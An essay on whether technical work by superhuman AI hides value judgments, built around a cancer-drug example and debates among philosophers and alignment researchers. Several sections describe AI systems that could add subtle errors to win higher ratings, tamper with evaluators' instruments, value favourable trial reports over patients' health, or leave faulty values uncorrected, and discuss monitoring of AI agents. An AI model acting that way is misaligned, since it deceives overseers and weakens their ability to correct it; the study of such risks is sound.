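# Value judgments in technical work done by superhuman AI

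## What it means to call a technical task value-neutral

A technical task is value-neutral if its correct result would be the same whatever anyone cares about. For example, a chemist who hopes to sell a compound as a medicine and a campaigner who hopes to keep it off the market should measure the same melting point. Much of science and engineering looks value-neutral from the outside, and in everyday speech "technical" and "value-neutral" mean nearly the same thing. The difference now has practical consequences because companies give AI systems a growing share of scientific and engineering work, including research on AI itself, and some of it may soon go beyond what any person can check. Where that work involves choices about what matters, an AI system may make those choices without anyone being able to notice.

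### Values and value judgments

In *An Introduction to Values and Science*, Elliott and Richards describe values as concepts that reflect people's ideals, preferences or goals. A value judgment is a choice that facts alone do not settle, because it depends on what matters and how much. The philosopher Matthew Brown reserves the term "value judgment" for conclusions people reach through careful inquiry into which values to hold. The broader definition also covers choices people make without thinking, and those are the easiest to pass on to a machine.

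Elliott and Richards use the example of a nuclear power plant. Engineers can estimate how likely the plant is to malfunction, but the estimate does not settle whether to accept the risk and build. Values can also enter into the estimate itself. Engineers have to decide whether to include safety data from all existing plants or only from similar ones, and how to extrapolate to a future that may differ from the past. Depending on those decisions, the estimate may come out too high or too low, and which error is more acceptable depends on how each would affect people. Engineers who give a range of possible outcomes instead face the same problem, because they still have to choose the range.

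Philosophers divide values into epistemic and non-epistemic ones. Epistemic values are standards that serve truth or understanding, such as accuracy, consistency and scope. Non-epistemic values are moral, social, economic and personal concerns, such as safety, fairness and cost. The distinction is blurry. For example, agreement with established theories usually counts in a hypothesis's favour, but it is a poor guide to the truth when those theories are wrong.

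Epistemic values also must be weighed against each other. Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, argued in 1977 that reasonable scientists could disagree about how much weight to give explanatory power, predictive accuracy and simplicity when choosing between theories. Elliott and Richards imagine a similar dispute among climate scientists. Some recommend a model because it is simple and consistent with earlier ones, while others prefer a model that they think represents the physical climate more accurately. The facts do not settle this dispute, even if nobody raises politics or ethics. So a task can involve no moral or political concerns and still not be value-neutral.

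A machine's output can be value-laden even if the machine has no wishes or prejudices. Elliott and Richards, following the philosopher Zina Ward, say that a choice can be value-laden in four ways: values may motivate it, justify it or causally influence it, or the choice may affect things that people value. Suppose a program with no motives sets a safety limit. The limit still needs a justification, any good justification will refer to how bad the harm would be, and the limit will affect the people exposed to that harm.

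### The value-free ideal

Many philosophers have held the value-free ideal, the view that non-epistemic values may guide the choice of topic and the use of results, but not the assessment of evidence. Few have held the stronger view that values play no part in science. Heather Douglas, the best-known critic of the value-free ideal, describes it as the demand that judgments internal to science be "as free as humanly possible of all social and ethical values". She finds the name somewhat inaccurate because the ideal allows epistemic values throughout.

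Elliott stresses in *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal* that the ideal is a view about what ought to happen. A defender can grant that scientists' values influence their conclusions all the time and still hold that scientists should resist that influence. The ideal therefore does not support the claim that technical work is already value-neutral.

Elliott reports that most scholars who work on the topic now reject the value-free ideal, chiefly because of inductive risk (the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis). He is himself a critic, and he is describing philosophers who specialise in values and science, not scientists in general. Gregor Betz and others still defend some version of the ideal, partly because a divided public needs a source of information that everyone can rely on.

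Even a successful defence of the value-free ideal would leave much open for AI systems. The ideal allows values to influence both the choice of research question and the decision about how to act on the answer. In human science, different people often make these choices, such as a funding agency and a regulator. An AI system with a long assignment may pick its own sub-questions, assess the evidence and act on what it finds, all in a single run. The ideal would exclude non-epistemic values only from the assessment of evidence.

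### A cancer drug, from target to trial

Suppose a company's only instruction to an AI system is to develop a cancer drug. Few aims are less controversial. Elliott and Richards use a cancer researcher's wish to save lives as an example of a value that everyone welcomes in science. The system then faces a series of decisions, roughly in this order.

| Decision | Does it look technical? | What facts alone may not settle |
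|---|---|---|
| Target: which cancer, and which protein in it to attack | The protein does, the cancer does not | Whether to help many patients a little or a few patients a lot |
| Evidence threshold: how good a compound's results must be before it goes forward | Yes | Whether it is worse to drop a good drug or to pursue a useless one |
| Animal and human tests: how many subjects, which patients, what comparison | The sample size does, the exposure of patients does not | What researchers may do to a subject in order to learn something |
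| Tolerated toxicity: how much harm the drug may do at the chosen dose | Yes, since it ends up as a number | How many bad weeks an extra month of life is worth |
| Changes to other systems on the way: shared databases, laboratory stocks, other teams' computing time | It hardly looks like a decision | Whose losses count, and which changes need permission |

AI researchers call changes like those in the last row "side effects", meaning changes in the world that a task causes but that were not its aim. The term as used here does not cover a drug's harm to the patient, which is toxicity.

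Setting the evidence threshold requires a value judgment, although it is the choice that looks most like arithmetic. Suppose the system has tested ten thousand compounds on tumour cells and needs a cut-off score for sending a compound on to animal tests. Raising the cut-off saves money and animals by excluding more useless compounds, but it also excludes more useful ones. Good data will show how often each kind of error occurs at each cut-off, but neither those data nor further measurements of the molecules will show which mixture of errors to prefer.

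Other steps in the same project are close to value-neutral. Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicts the shape into which a protein folds, and the protein has that shape whether or not anyone wants the drug. These steps alternate with steps like the cut-off, often within the same piece of code, and both kinds appear in the code as numbers.

### Superhuman tasks and the state of automated research

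A superhuman task is one that an AI system does better than any person, so that people cannot fully check the result. *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) describes something close to this. Mario Krenn's research group uses AI programs to design physics experiments, and the programs have found set-ups that, according to the paper, no human physicist could find. These include very sensitive detectors for gravitational waves. People usually need weeks to understand why such a design works.

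Still, this is a mild case. Laboratories have built many of the experiments, so physicists could see that the designs worked, and Krenn's group later wrote an algorithm, Theseus, whose solutions people can usually understand at once. The long-term harms of a cancer drug can't be tested so quickly. And no experiment could confirm that the tolerated level of toxicity is right, because it would measure the harm but not whether the harm was acceptable.

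AI companies publish figures on how much research AI systems already do, but only for AI research, and the companies measure this themselves. In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", its term for a system that works under people's direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would keep a skilled human busy for a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents (systems that work through many steps of a task on their own) for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents had done less work than the humans. The agents still needed a good deal of steering, with at least one intervention in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and calls its measurement efforts preliminary.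 Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, followed later that month with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers the share of research that AI performs, the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of computing power. To measure AI's share of research, the company rates its work on a scale from 0, with no AI involved, to 5, with no human involved. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. On this scale, "leads" means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Over 90 per cent of the work is at that level or the one below, where AI does large chunks under close direction, and none of it is fully autonomous. According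 to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that the field lacks standard methods and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk.

Outsiders can check little of this. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from a Georgetown University research centre, says the available evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. The evaluation organisation METR has since had unusually deep access to Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports METR's main conclusion that AI capabilities are advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the acceleration. But Anthropic had the right to redact, and METR's *Independent Assessment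 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to take the conclusion largely on METR's word.

The figures measure how much work has moved to machines, but for value judgments it matters more which work has moved. OpenAI sorts its agents' activity with a taxonomy from the research organisation Epoch AI, which splits AI research into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. High-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what the agents produce, and OpenAI states that "people still set our research priorities". In theory, this leaves the most obvious value judgments to people. In the cancer project, the same division of labour would leave the choice of cancer to people and the evidence threshold to the agents.

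### Three claims that people run together

Someone who is relaxed about handing technical work to AI systems may have any of three claims in mind.

1. Technical work contains no value judgments. Call this the neutrality claim.
2. Technical work contains some value judgments, but people can take them out and keep them, either by stating their values as inputs or by applying them to the outputs. This is the separation view.
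3. Technical work contains some value judgments, but the values they call for are familiar, and an AI system trained on human data has already learned them. This is the only-new-knowledge view, so called because on this view a superhuman task adds facts and methods and nothing else.

The three views are easy to confuse because they all seem to make the handover safe, but they imply different ways of setting the limit on the cancer drug's toxicity. Under the neutrality claim, biology and statistics fix the right limit, and the system's job is to find it. Under the separation view, doctors, patients and regulators decide beforehand how much harm they will accept for how much extra life, and the system works within their decision. Under the only-new-knowledge view, the system may set the limit itself, much as a good cancer doctor would, because its training data contain so much of what people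 think about such trade-offs.

Different evidence counts against each view. One clear example of a choice that facts do not settle would refute the claim that all technical work is neutral, and the cut-off score seems to be one. A narrower claim about protein shapes or melting points would still stand. The separation view allows for many such choices, as long as people can find them and separate them from the technical work. It is hard to defend if there are too many to separate, or if nobody can recognise them before the work is under way. The only-new-knowledge view does not require anyone to separate these choices. It fails if AI systems have not learned the relevant values or do not act on them, or if new understanding raises value questions that existing human values do not settle, as the new-questions view holds.

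Evidence that AI systems are good at research does not show which of these views is right. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay of June 2026, cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Success rates rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later. But reproduction is close to value-neutral, because the paper supplies the right answer, so a system that is excellent at it could still be poor at choosing a toxicity limit.

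How much oversight people must be able to provide depends on which of the claims is right. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, ask whether people's ability to oversee AI research can keep pace as that research speeds up. If the neutrality claim or the only-new-knowledge view is right, people would still want to know that a superhuman result is correct, but they would not need to be able to judge each one for its values. If the separation view is right, they need to exercise judgment only over inputs and outputs that they can understand. If all three are wrong, someone has to judge the choices inside the work, including work that no person can fully follow.

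By Anthropic's figures, about 30,000 agents were working on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, an automated monitor checks every action before it happens, a second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human. The company designed this monitoring to catch both immediate threats and behaviours that develop gradually across several agents. If one agent sets an evidence threshold a little too low in otherwise competent work, that might well count as neither.

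## The view that superhuman tasks need only new knowledge

An agent that sets an evidence threshold without anyone noticing does no harm if it sets the threshold where a careful person would have. The only-new-knowledge view predicts that the agent will set it there, even when no chemist could understand the chemistry, because it has already learned from people how to make such judgments.

This section reconstructs the view from several writers, each of whom holds only part of it. Most of them were arguing about the larger question of whether people can keep advanced AI systems under control.

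### The argument step by step

1. A superhuman technical task requires facts and methods that people lack, but the value judgments in it are of kinds that people already make.
2. AI systems learn human values from human text and human feedback, and they learn them before they can do superhuman work.
3. Values learned on familiar cases carry over to unfamiliar ones, at least as far as the system's abilities do.
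4. A system that has learned these values acts on them when it works.

If all four premises are true, a system that does a superhuman task will make the value judgments in it about as well as a decent, well-informed person would.

The new-questions view denies premise 1, but we can assume for now that the premise is true. Premise 2 has become hard to deny, and even harsh critics of the optimists accept most of it. Premise 3 has some good arguments for it, but nearly all of them concern how well a system judges a case that someone puts to it. The conclusion is about what the system does in the middle of a long project, when nobody has put the case to it. Only premise 4 connects the two, so the argument depends on it most, yet it has the least evidence.

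### Why values might come cheaply

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope confidently defended premise 2 in their essay *AI is easy to control*, which put the risk of human extinction from AI at only 1 per cent (reported in Steven Byrnes, 2023, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*). They argue that almost everyone in a society shares and understands its values, so those values "cannot be very complex" (quoted in Mikhail Samin, 2023, *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*). Science and technology can become ever more complex because people divide the labour, they say, but children have to be able to learn values within a few years.

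This contrast resembles the only-new-knowledge view, since it lets knowledge grow without limit while the description of human values stays small. It works better for basic values than for judgments about how much weight to give competing considerations, which technical work requires. A seven-year-old knows that it is wrong to make people ill but not what rate of nerve damage is acceptable in a cancer trial. Adults who have a view on that mostly got it from medical training or from being ill, and they disagree with one another. Samin accepts that an AI system can learn human values, and guesses that a full description of them would take up less than a gigabyte. He objects that people still could not write that description down as a target for the system to pursue.

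Beren Millidge argues for premises 2 and 3 together in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). Here "alignment" means getting an AI system to pursue what people want, "capabilities" are what the system can do, and either "generalizes" if it holds up in situations unlike those in training. Pessimists had claimed that capabilities generalize further, so a system that rapidly improved itself would keep its skill but lose its good aims. Millidge came to doubt this after reading an offhand remark in a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, people rate a language model's answers, a second program called a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The paper conjectured that the reward model usually generalizes better than the language model, which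 would suggest that judging may generalize better than doing.

One piece of evidence is that reward models take little effort to build. Developers often make one by adding a small network, or even a single layer, to a large language model, and the result works well. This suggests that the large model already contains most of what is needed to judge answers. Millidge adds that language models are not obviously worse than humans at telling ethical from unethical situations, as one would expect given how much human discussion of values is in their training data.

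There are also more general reasons to think judging is easier than doing. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, and people can often see that an imagined situation would be good without knowing how to bring it about. Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they are good at getting it. Millidge concludes that values come mostly "for free" with general training on text.

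This is persuasive for situations that people can understand quickly, but less so for a trial protocol. To judge whether a dosing schedule is acceptable, one has to know what it will do to patients' kidneys in ten years, and finding that out may be as hard as designing the schedule. Samin makes the same point about plans in general, arguing that knowing what people would say about an action's consequences is not enough, because seeing all of those consequences takes intelligence. A defender of the view can fairly answer that the missing knowledge is factual and that a superhuman system would have it, but the value judgment then depends on a forecast that no person can fully check.

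Millidge also argues that uncertainty is easier to handle when judging outcomes than when acting. A system that is unsure whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad, but a system that is unsure how to reach a goal has to explore. Assuming the worst suits outlandish plans, where doing nothing is a safe alternative. In drug development, however, doing nothing also leads to deaths. A system that treats every doubtful compound as bad gives up some good drugs to avoid pursuing useless ones, and that tradeoff is one of the value judgments at issue.

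On this topic, the weakest argument is Millidge's claim that almost all human problems come from not knowing what one wants or being unable to get it, and very few from mistaking a bad situation for a good one. But a toxicity limit is hard to set because people don't know what they want. Few healthy people could say how many bad weeks they would accept for an extra month of life, and some would change their answer once they fell ill.

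The essay does not claim that alignment is solved. It leaves open whose values to instil, and Millidge admits to not fully understanding how training gives an agent its values. A reward model can also have blind spots, and a more powerful model trained hard against it may find them.

### Models of approval and models made from human text

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed a version of the idea that depends less on a system's motives. He suggested using machine learning to build models that predict human approval, which could then guide other AI systems. In the cancer project, one program would propose protocols, and another would predict how patients, doctors and regulators would react to each. The first program would not need to care about patients, as long as the developers let it proceed only with protocols that the second predicted these people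 would approve of.

This arrangement relies on the approval model, and what people approve of can differ from what they want. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, raises this worry in a comment under Byrnes's essay. Training a system to produce work that looks good to human evaluators may teach it to add subtle errors that win a higher score than the work deserves, or to tamper with the instruments that the evaluators rely on. If the work is superhuman and regulators cannot understand a protocol, their reaction is also a poor guide. The approval model would have to predict what they would say if they did understand it, and there are no records of that to learn from.

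The case also draws on where language models get their concepts. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that developers first train current models on a vast amount of human content, which plausibly gives the models many human-like representations. The models have to grasp concepts such as helpfulness and harmlessness very early. One can argue from this that a model that has absorbed how people think will extend human values about as far as people would, and in much the same directions.

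That claim is modest because it requires only that a question be hard for a model if a thoughtful cancer doctor would find it hard, not that the model have moral insight beyond our own. Marks, who is otherwise worried, grants a similar point, that AI systems should have little difficulty imitating human value judgments, including people's uncertainty about them.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses a thought experiment to argue against this view in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*. Suppose developers had a large record of the mathematician John von Neumann's thoughts and trained an AI system to think as he did. Thinking that way, the system might notice that it is not human and work out its own motives before helping anyone. Von Neumann might well have done the same in its position. So an AI system that reasons exactly as a person does may still reach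 different conclusions, because it may have different motives.

The strand also depends on how developers train future systems. Byrnes expects the most powerful ones to resemble the human brain more than a language model. They would keep learning as they worked, and their design would separate predictions from desires. After its first stage of training, a language model imitates human writing automatically, whereas people imitate each other only when they want to. Byrnes therefore asked Belrose and Pope to disavow their essay in advance for the case where future AI is of another kind. In the comments under his essay, Belrose flatly denied that their arguments depend on anything like a language model. She wrote that they hold wherever developers align a system by adjusting its network directly, rather than by offering it rewards and punishments.

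Belrose may be right about control in general, but the argument from human text depends on a system having learned from a lot of it. A system that learned most of what it knows from molecular simulations and laboratory results would have seen much less human text. A drug company might well prefer such a system, since useful books cover only a small fraction of molecules.

### Which changes are important

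The main objection to the view that superhuman tasks need only new knowledge is that a system can know all the facts without knowing which of them matter. Suppose a company asks for a drug that cures a cancer without any other important change in the patient. One candidate raises the patient's level of thyroid-stimulating hormone by 5 per cent. Another raises serotonin by 5 per cent and noticeably alters the patient's emotional state. Most people would care much more about the second change, but a system could understand the chemistry of both substances perfectly and still have no reason to treat them differently.

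Alignment researchers call "important change" a value-laden category, meaning that its boundary depends on what people care about. The facts are compatible with any ranking of what matters, so a system could coherently treat changes in thyroid levels as important and ignore changes in mood, and no experiment would show that it had made a mistake. People's actual ranking is also complicated. The changes that matter to us have little in common physically, so a purely biological description of them would be very long, and a small set of training examples would probably miss parts of it.

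People tend to underestimate how much technical work depends on value judgments because they sort important changes from trivial ones without effort. People who agree about everything alcohol does to the liver can still disagree about whether vodka is a poison, even though "poison" sounds like a term from chemistry. The same difficulty arises in deciding what counts as a person and when a simulated brain is good enough. Some researchers would avoid this sorting by having a system keep all its effects small, whether or not anyone cares about them, but this has drawbacks too.

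The objection refutes a careless version of the view, in which understanding biology better is enough to make a system's decisions about toxicity better. It is a much weaker objection to premise 2, because human text contains more than biology. People constantly write about their moods, about drugs that dulled their emotions, and about whether the benefits were worth it. A language model trained on this text has the information that even a perfect knowledge of biochemistry would not provide, and it should easily be able to tell which of the two candidates deserves a warning. Belrose and Pope go further in a passage that Samin quotes, calling current models "already very capable" of morally evaluating complex actions that a superintelligence might take.

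The reply even covers some substances that nobody has written about. Suppose the drug blocks a protein with no known function, and the system works out that patients who take it will slowly lose interest in their families. Nobody has described the effect of blocking that protein, but people have written a great deal about what it is like to lose interest in one's family, and whom it affects. The system has discovered a new effect that can be judged by a value people already hold. Cases like this are the best evidence for the only-new-knowledge view, and there may be many of them in medicine.

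Still, in both versions of the case, the model is given the consequence that matters. Samin observes that language models can evaluate consequences presented to them, though no better than people can. In a real project, the system would have thousands of measured changes, with nobody asking about any of them. It would have to pick out the serotonin reading, work out what it means for the patient's mood, and give up some effectiveness against the tumour because of it. A correct answer to a direct question shows that the system has the knowledge to do this, but not that it would make the effort or accept the loss of effectiveness.

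### Knowing what people value and acting on it

Soares accuses Belrose and Pope of confusing the claim that an AI system will be able to work out what people want with the claim that it will care. He says the first was "never under dispute". He considers the second the hard part, and expects that by default the system will not care. Samin agrees, and adds that a good understanding of human values would make it easier for a system with other aims to act as if it shared those values.

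Soares illustrates the difference with contraception. Natural selection shaped humans to leave descendants, yet humans invented birth control. They knew where babies come from, but they wanted sex and other things that used to lead to descendants, and they pursued those things once they had the means. Soares fears that training will likewise produce systems whose goals match ours only under training conditions.

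One of the essay's two authors, evidently Pope, replied in the comments that Soares had misread it. He rejects the comparison with evolution altogether because he thinks evolution and neural network training work too differently for one to predict the other. He wrote that the section on values was about the order in which a system learns things and how easily human values become the basis of its decisions. He argued that because these values are easy to learn and to connect to decision-making, a system that grows step by step will be aligned before it is capable enough to destroy civilisation. Belrose and Pope also think that a system that learns morality first will want to help people keep it moral. If they are right, a drug-designing system would have had sound values long before it surpassed any chemist.

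This argument does support premise 4, but how strongly depends largely on whether human values are easier to learn than their close substitutes. In an example from Marks, a system learns before its final training that human overseers reward it by pressing a thumbs-up button. Throughout that training, the overseers press the button whenever they are happy and at no other time. The system could come to value happy humans or pressed buttons. Both are about equally simple for a system that understands the world well, and training rewards both equally. In drug development, a system could similarly come to value healthy patients or favourable trial reports, which differ when a harm appears after the trial has ended.

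The claim that values generalize well therefore depends on the values being robust. If a system is robustly motivated to avoid harming patients, that motive can guide it in situations nobody foresaw, including ones where nobody knows how to cure the disease. Critics doubt that the motive would be that robust. It may hold in every training situation but fail once the system has spent months developing its own concepts and has new options. Research is especially likely to put a system in this position, because the purpose of research is to produce new concepts and options.

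Belrose set a fair standard for worries of this kind in a comment on Byrnes's essay. She wrote that the instability of systems that keep learning hurts their capabilities as well as their alignment. By this standard, a pessimist would have to show that alignment suffers significantly more, and in ways that developers could not notice during training and evaluation.

An argument that has gained support in 2026 is meant to meet the first half of this demand. Suppose training has left the drug system with two small faults. It overestimates how fast the liver breaks down certain compounds, and it gives slightly too little weight to long-term nerve damage. The first fault will cause wrong predictions, which laboratory results will contradict. A capable system will trace the error and correct it, because it needs accurate predictions for whatever it is trying to achieve. The second fault doesn't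 interfere with anything the system is trying to achieve. The system might even notice this fault and leave it alone, since it would judge any change to its values by its current values.

A system that strongly wanted to hold the values its developers intended would correct the second fault too, but the developers would first have to instil that desire. Training has a similar asymmetry. Training on almost any demanding task makes a model more capable, even if the developers have misunderstood the task, but instilling good values requires feedback that rewards precisely the right thing. If raters are a little too fond of flattery, a model that flatters will score higher than an honest one.

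If this is right, premise 3 is too strong as it stands. Values may carry over well, but only people can correct them, whereas real-world results also correct abilities. How serious that is depends on the second half of Belrose's demand. She can point out that developers have considerable power to correct a system, since they can interrupt its reasoning, make it explain itself in human language or restore an earlier version. These measures work only if someone can tell that a correction is needed. People can tell when a chatbot flatters them, but they would find it much harder to tell that a toxicity limit is 3 per cent too high in a protocol that nobody fully understands.

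Belrose and Pope would let AI systems do part of the checking, with each generation of controllable systems helping to control the next. Samin replies that the success of present systems at overseeing systems no smarter than themselves is weak evidence about whether AI can oversee superhuman ones. Marks guesses that this is his biggest disagreement with Belrose and Pope, and he asks for a concrete proposal in place of their general expectation. In the cancer project, an older and more trusted system could review the toxicity limit, but only if it could follow the reasoning behind the limit.

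### Experiments on how trained values carry over

Researchers have begun to test how far trained values carry over. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage called "midtraining" between a language model's general training on text and its ordinary alignment training, the final training in how to behave. In this stage, they trained models on synthetic documents discussing the model's "spec", a written statement of how it should behave. Two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which spec the documents had discussed. The method also substantially reduced "agentic misalignment", which is harmful behaviour by models acting on their own.

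This is good news for developers, because they can influence how values carry over, but its implications for premise 3 are mixed. If the same alignment training can lead to different values, that training does not by itself determine what a model will do elsewhere. Two drug-designing systems could have given the same answer to every toxicity question in their final training and still set different limits for a new class of drug, and comparing them on familiar drugs would not reveal the difference.

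OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a more discouraging result. The researchers trained a model on either aligned or misaligned documents, then tested it on material increasingly different from those documents. The choice of documents affected how aligned the model was on tests similar to the training material, but this effect disappeared as the tests became less similar. On more realistic evaluations of chat and agent work, the two kinds of documents led to scores that were not substantially different.

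OpenAI calls these early negative results and remains hopeful about other kinds of midtraining. The results concern one model and one method, and Li and colleagues did get improvements in agents. But the effect faded in agent work, which counts somewhat against the only-new-knowledge view. A drug-designing system would do that kind of work, while a direct question about serotonin is much closer to the text from which a model learned its values.

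Neither experiment tested value judgments inside scientific work. Researchers could test premise 4 more directly by giving agents a drug-design problem with a mood change hidden among thousands of measurements, and recording how often they lowered the dose without being asked. Later, the researchers would ask the same agents directly whether the change mattered. If nearly all of them answered correctly but only half had lowered the dose, the difference would show how often agents fail to act on values they know. Researchers could run this test now on drugs that people understand, but applying the result to drugs that nobody understands would again rely on premise 3.

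## The view that value judgments can be separated from technical work

An AI system that knows what people value but does not act on it would be less of a problem if people made the value judgments themselves, as the separation view proposes. In the cancer project, the system would only estimate how likely a compound is to damage patients' nerves, and doctors, patients and regulators would decide whether that likelihood is acceptable.

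Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether human scientists can separate value judgments from their technical work, and most of their arguments apply to AI with little change.

### How sure is sure enough

The modern debate goes back to Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), where "qua" means "in the role of". Rudner thought that pointing out that values help scientists choose their topics, or that scientists have prejudices, was too weak an argument against the value-free ideal, because its defenders can accept both points.

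Rudner's own argument concerns accepting or rejecting hypotheses, which scientists do as part of the scientific method. No amount of evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We want much stronger evidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project physicists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

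A short calculation shows how the required confidence depends on the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that a hypothesis is true, for instance that the cancer drug causes no lasting nerve damage at the proposed dose. Let A be the loss from accepting the hypothesis if it is false, and R the loss from rejecting it if it is true. Accepting leads to a loss only if the hypothesis is false, so the expected loss is (1 − p) × A. Rejecting leads to a loss only if the hypothesis is true, so the expected loss is p × R. Accepting is at least as good as rejecting when

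(1 − p) × A ≤ p × R,

which rearranges to

p ≥ A / (A + R).

Suppose the data make it 95 per cent probable that the drug is safe in this respect, and set R at 1.

| Loss from accepting a false claim of safety | Threshold A / (A + R) | Expected loss from accepting | Expected loss from rejecting | Decision at p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 9 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.95 | Accept |
| A = 99 | 0.99 | 4.95 | 0.95 | Reject |

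Both rows use the same data, so a company and a regulator could agree about every patient in the trial and still reach opposite decisions.

Markus Dressel, in *Inductive risk* (2022), derives the same threshold from four outcomes. A is the difference in value between avoiding an error and making it, and R is the difference in value between having a truth and missing it. R therefore includes the benefits a safe drug would have had for patients. People easily forget these benefits because no one can identify the patients a rejected drug would have helped.

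Statisticians face a similar choice when they set a significance level, which limits how often a test will report an effect that does not exist. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook's admission that the common levels, such as 5 per cent, rest on custom. An AI system that picks up the 5 per cent level from its training data also adopts a judgment about errors that other people made for other purposes.

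### Reporting a probability and leaving the decision to others

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires judging how bad an error would be, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. He argued that they should work out how probable each hypothesis is on the available evidence and let other people decide how to act on those probabilities.

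His main reason was that scientists do not know how people will use their results. Suppose a sample from a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The hypothesis that the whole batch is free of active virus does not specify what the vaccine is for. It might be for children or for pet monkeys, and the evidence could be good enough for monkeys but not for children. A scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis once and for all will therefore give either the doctor or the vet the wrong answer. Always using the strictest standard would not help, because it is too strict for everyone with less at stake.

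The cancer drug might also be used by two groups: dying patients who have no other treatment, and healthy people who have a high genetic risk and would take it as a precaution. Wrongly calling the drug safe might be 9 times as bad as wrongly calling it unsafe for the dying patients, and 99 times as bad for the healthy people. At p = 0.95, the dying patients should take the drug and the healthy people should not. An AI system that reports only "safe" or "unsafe" therefore misleads one group, but both groups can use the probability if the system reports it.

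Jeffrey admitted that his proposal faced great difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence makes a hypothesis probable, and even then it would be hard to put into practice. It also differs greatly from ordinary science, whose textbooks state Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism as laws without adding a probability. AI may reduce the practical difficulty, since a machine can attach a probability to every claim in a long report. People can check some of these probabilities without following the reasoning behind them, because about 95 per cent of the claims given a probability of 95 per cent should turn out to be true. But this check works only for claims whose truth people eventually learn, and it could take ten years to learn about nerve damage.

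Rudner had already considered the idea of reporting probabilities and thought that it would not remove the need for value judgments. A scientist who states that the probability is 0.95 has accepted the hypothesis that it is 0.95, which requires another value judgment. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses of any kind, including those about probabilities. The reply has some force, because a person can be 95 per cent confident of something without first deciding to accept that they are. Still, Jeffrey considered the objection one of the most serious against his view and conceded that such difficulties might be fatal to it.

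In *Hypothetical value judgements* (2024), Gerhard Schurz argues that the regress soon stops making any practical difference. Suppose scientists can say only that the risk of error probably lies between 4 and 6 per cent. They can use the middle of the range or both of its ends, and any doubt about the range will hardly matter. For the drug, this would put p between 0.94 and 0.96. Anyone who thinks a false claim of safety is less than about 16 times as bad as a missed safe drug can still accept the claim, and anyone who thinks it is more than 24 times as bad can still reject it, so the range leaves the decision open only for people whose view falls between those figures.

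Schurz's reply works well when the range is narrow, but for a new class of compound, an honest range might be 0.60 to 0.995. Everyone who puts the ratio between 1.5 and 199 would then get no answer, including both the dying patients and the healthy carriers.

Another weakness of Jeffrey's division of labour is that scientists use hypotheses in their own work as well as passing them on. They cannot allow for every rival possibility in each new experiment, so at some point they take one for granted and build on it. An AI agent in the cancer project would do the same when it assumed that its tumour cells were uncontaminated and started testing compounds on them, without giving a doctor or regulator a probability at that point.

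The philosopher Isaac Levi, answering Rudner in 1960, agreed that scientists accept hypotheses but denied that they need to consider the practical consequences when doing so. In Levi's view, someone seeking the truth takes on certain standards of inference, and these already settle how cautious to be. He later developed this idea into a theory of epistemic utilities, which measure how good an outcome is for inquiry. On his account, A would measure how bad it is to believe something false, and R how bad it is to remain in doubt about something true. Neither depends on whether children or monkeys receive the vaccine.

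Levi's scientist is not strictly value-neutral, because inquirers still have to decide how to weigh error against ignorance, but these values are epistemic. The drawback of this solution is that accepting a hypothesis no longer justifies acting on it. If inquiry requires a probability of 0.90, the system may accept at 0.95 that the drug is safe, but a doctor who needs 0.99 should still refuse to prescribe it. People can keep these two decisions separate when a scientist makes one and a doctor makes the other. This is much harder when a single agent writes "no nerve damage" in its notes and, forty steps later, uses them to plan the next dose.

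### Hedged claims and conditional advice

Gregor Betz would protect the value-free ideal by having scientists hedge their claims until no serious value dispute affects them. *Sisyphean science* (Menon and Stegenga 2023) describes his strategy as a gradual retreat. If people with different values disagree about whether the evidence supports an exact probability, scientists should give a range. If the range is controversial, they should describe the likelihood in words, and if that is controversial too, they should only list the serious possibilities.

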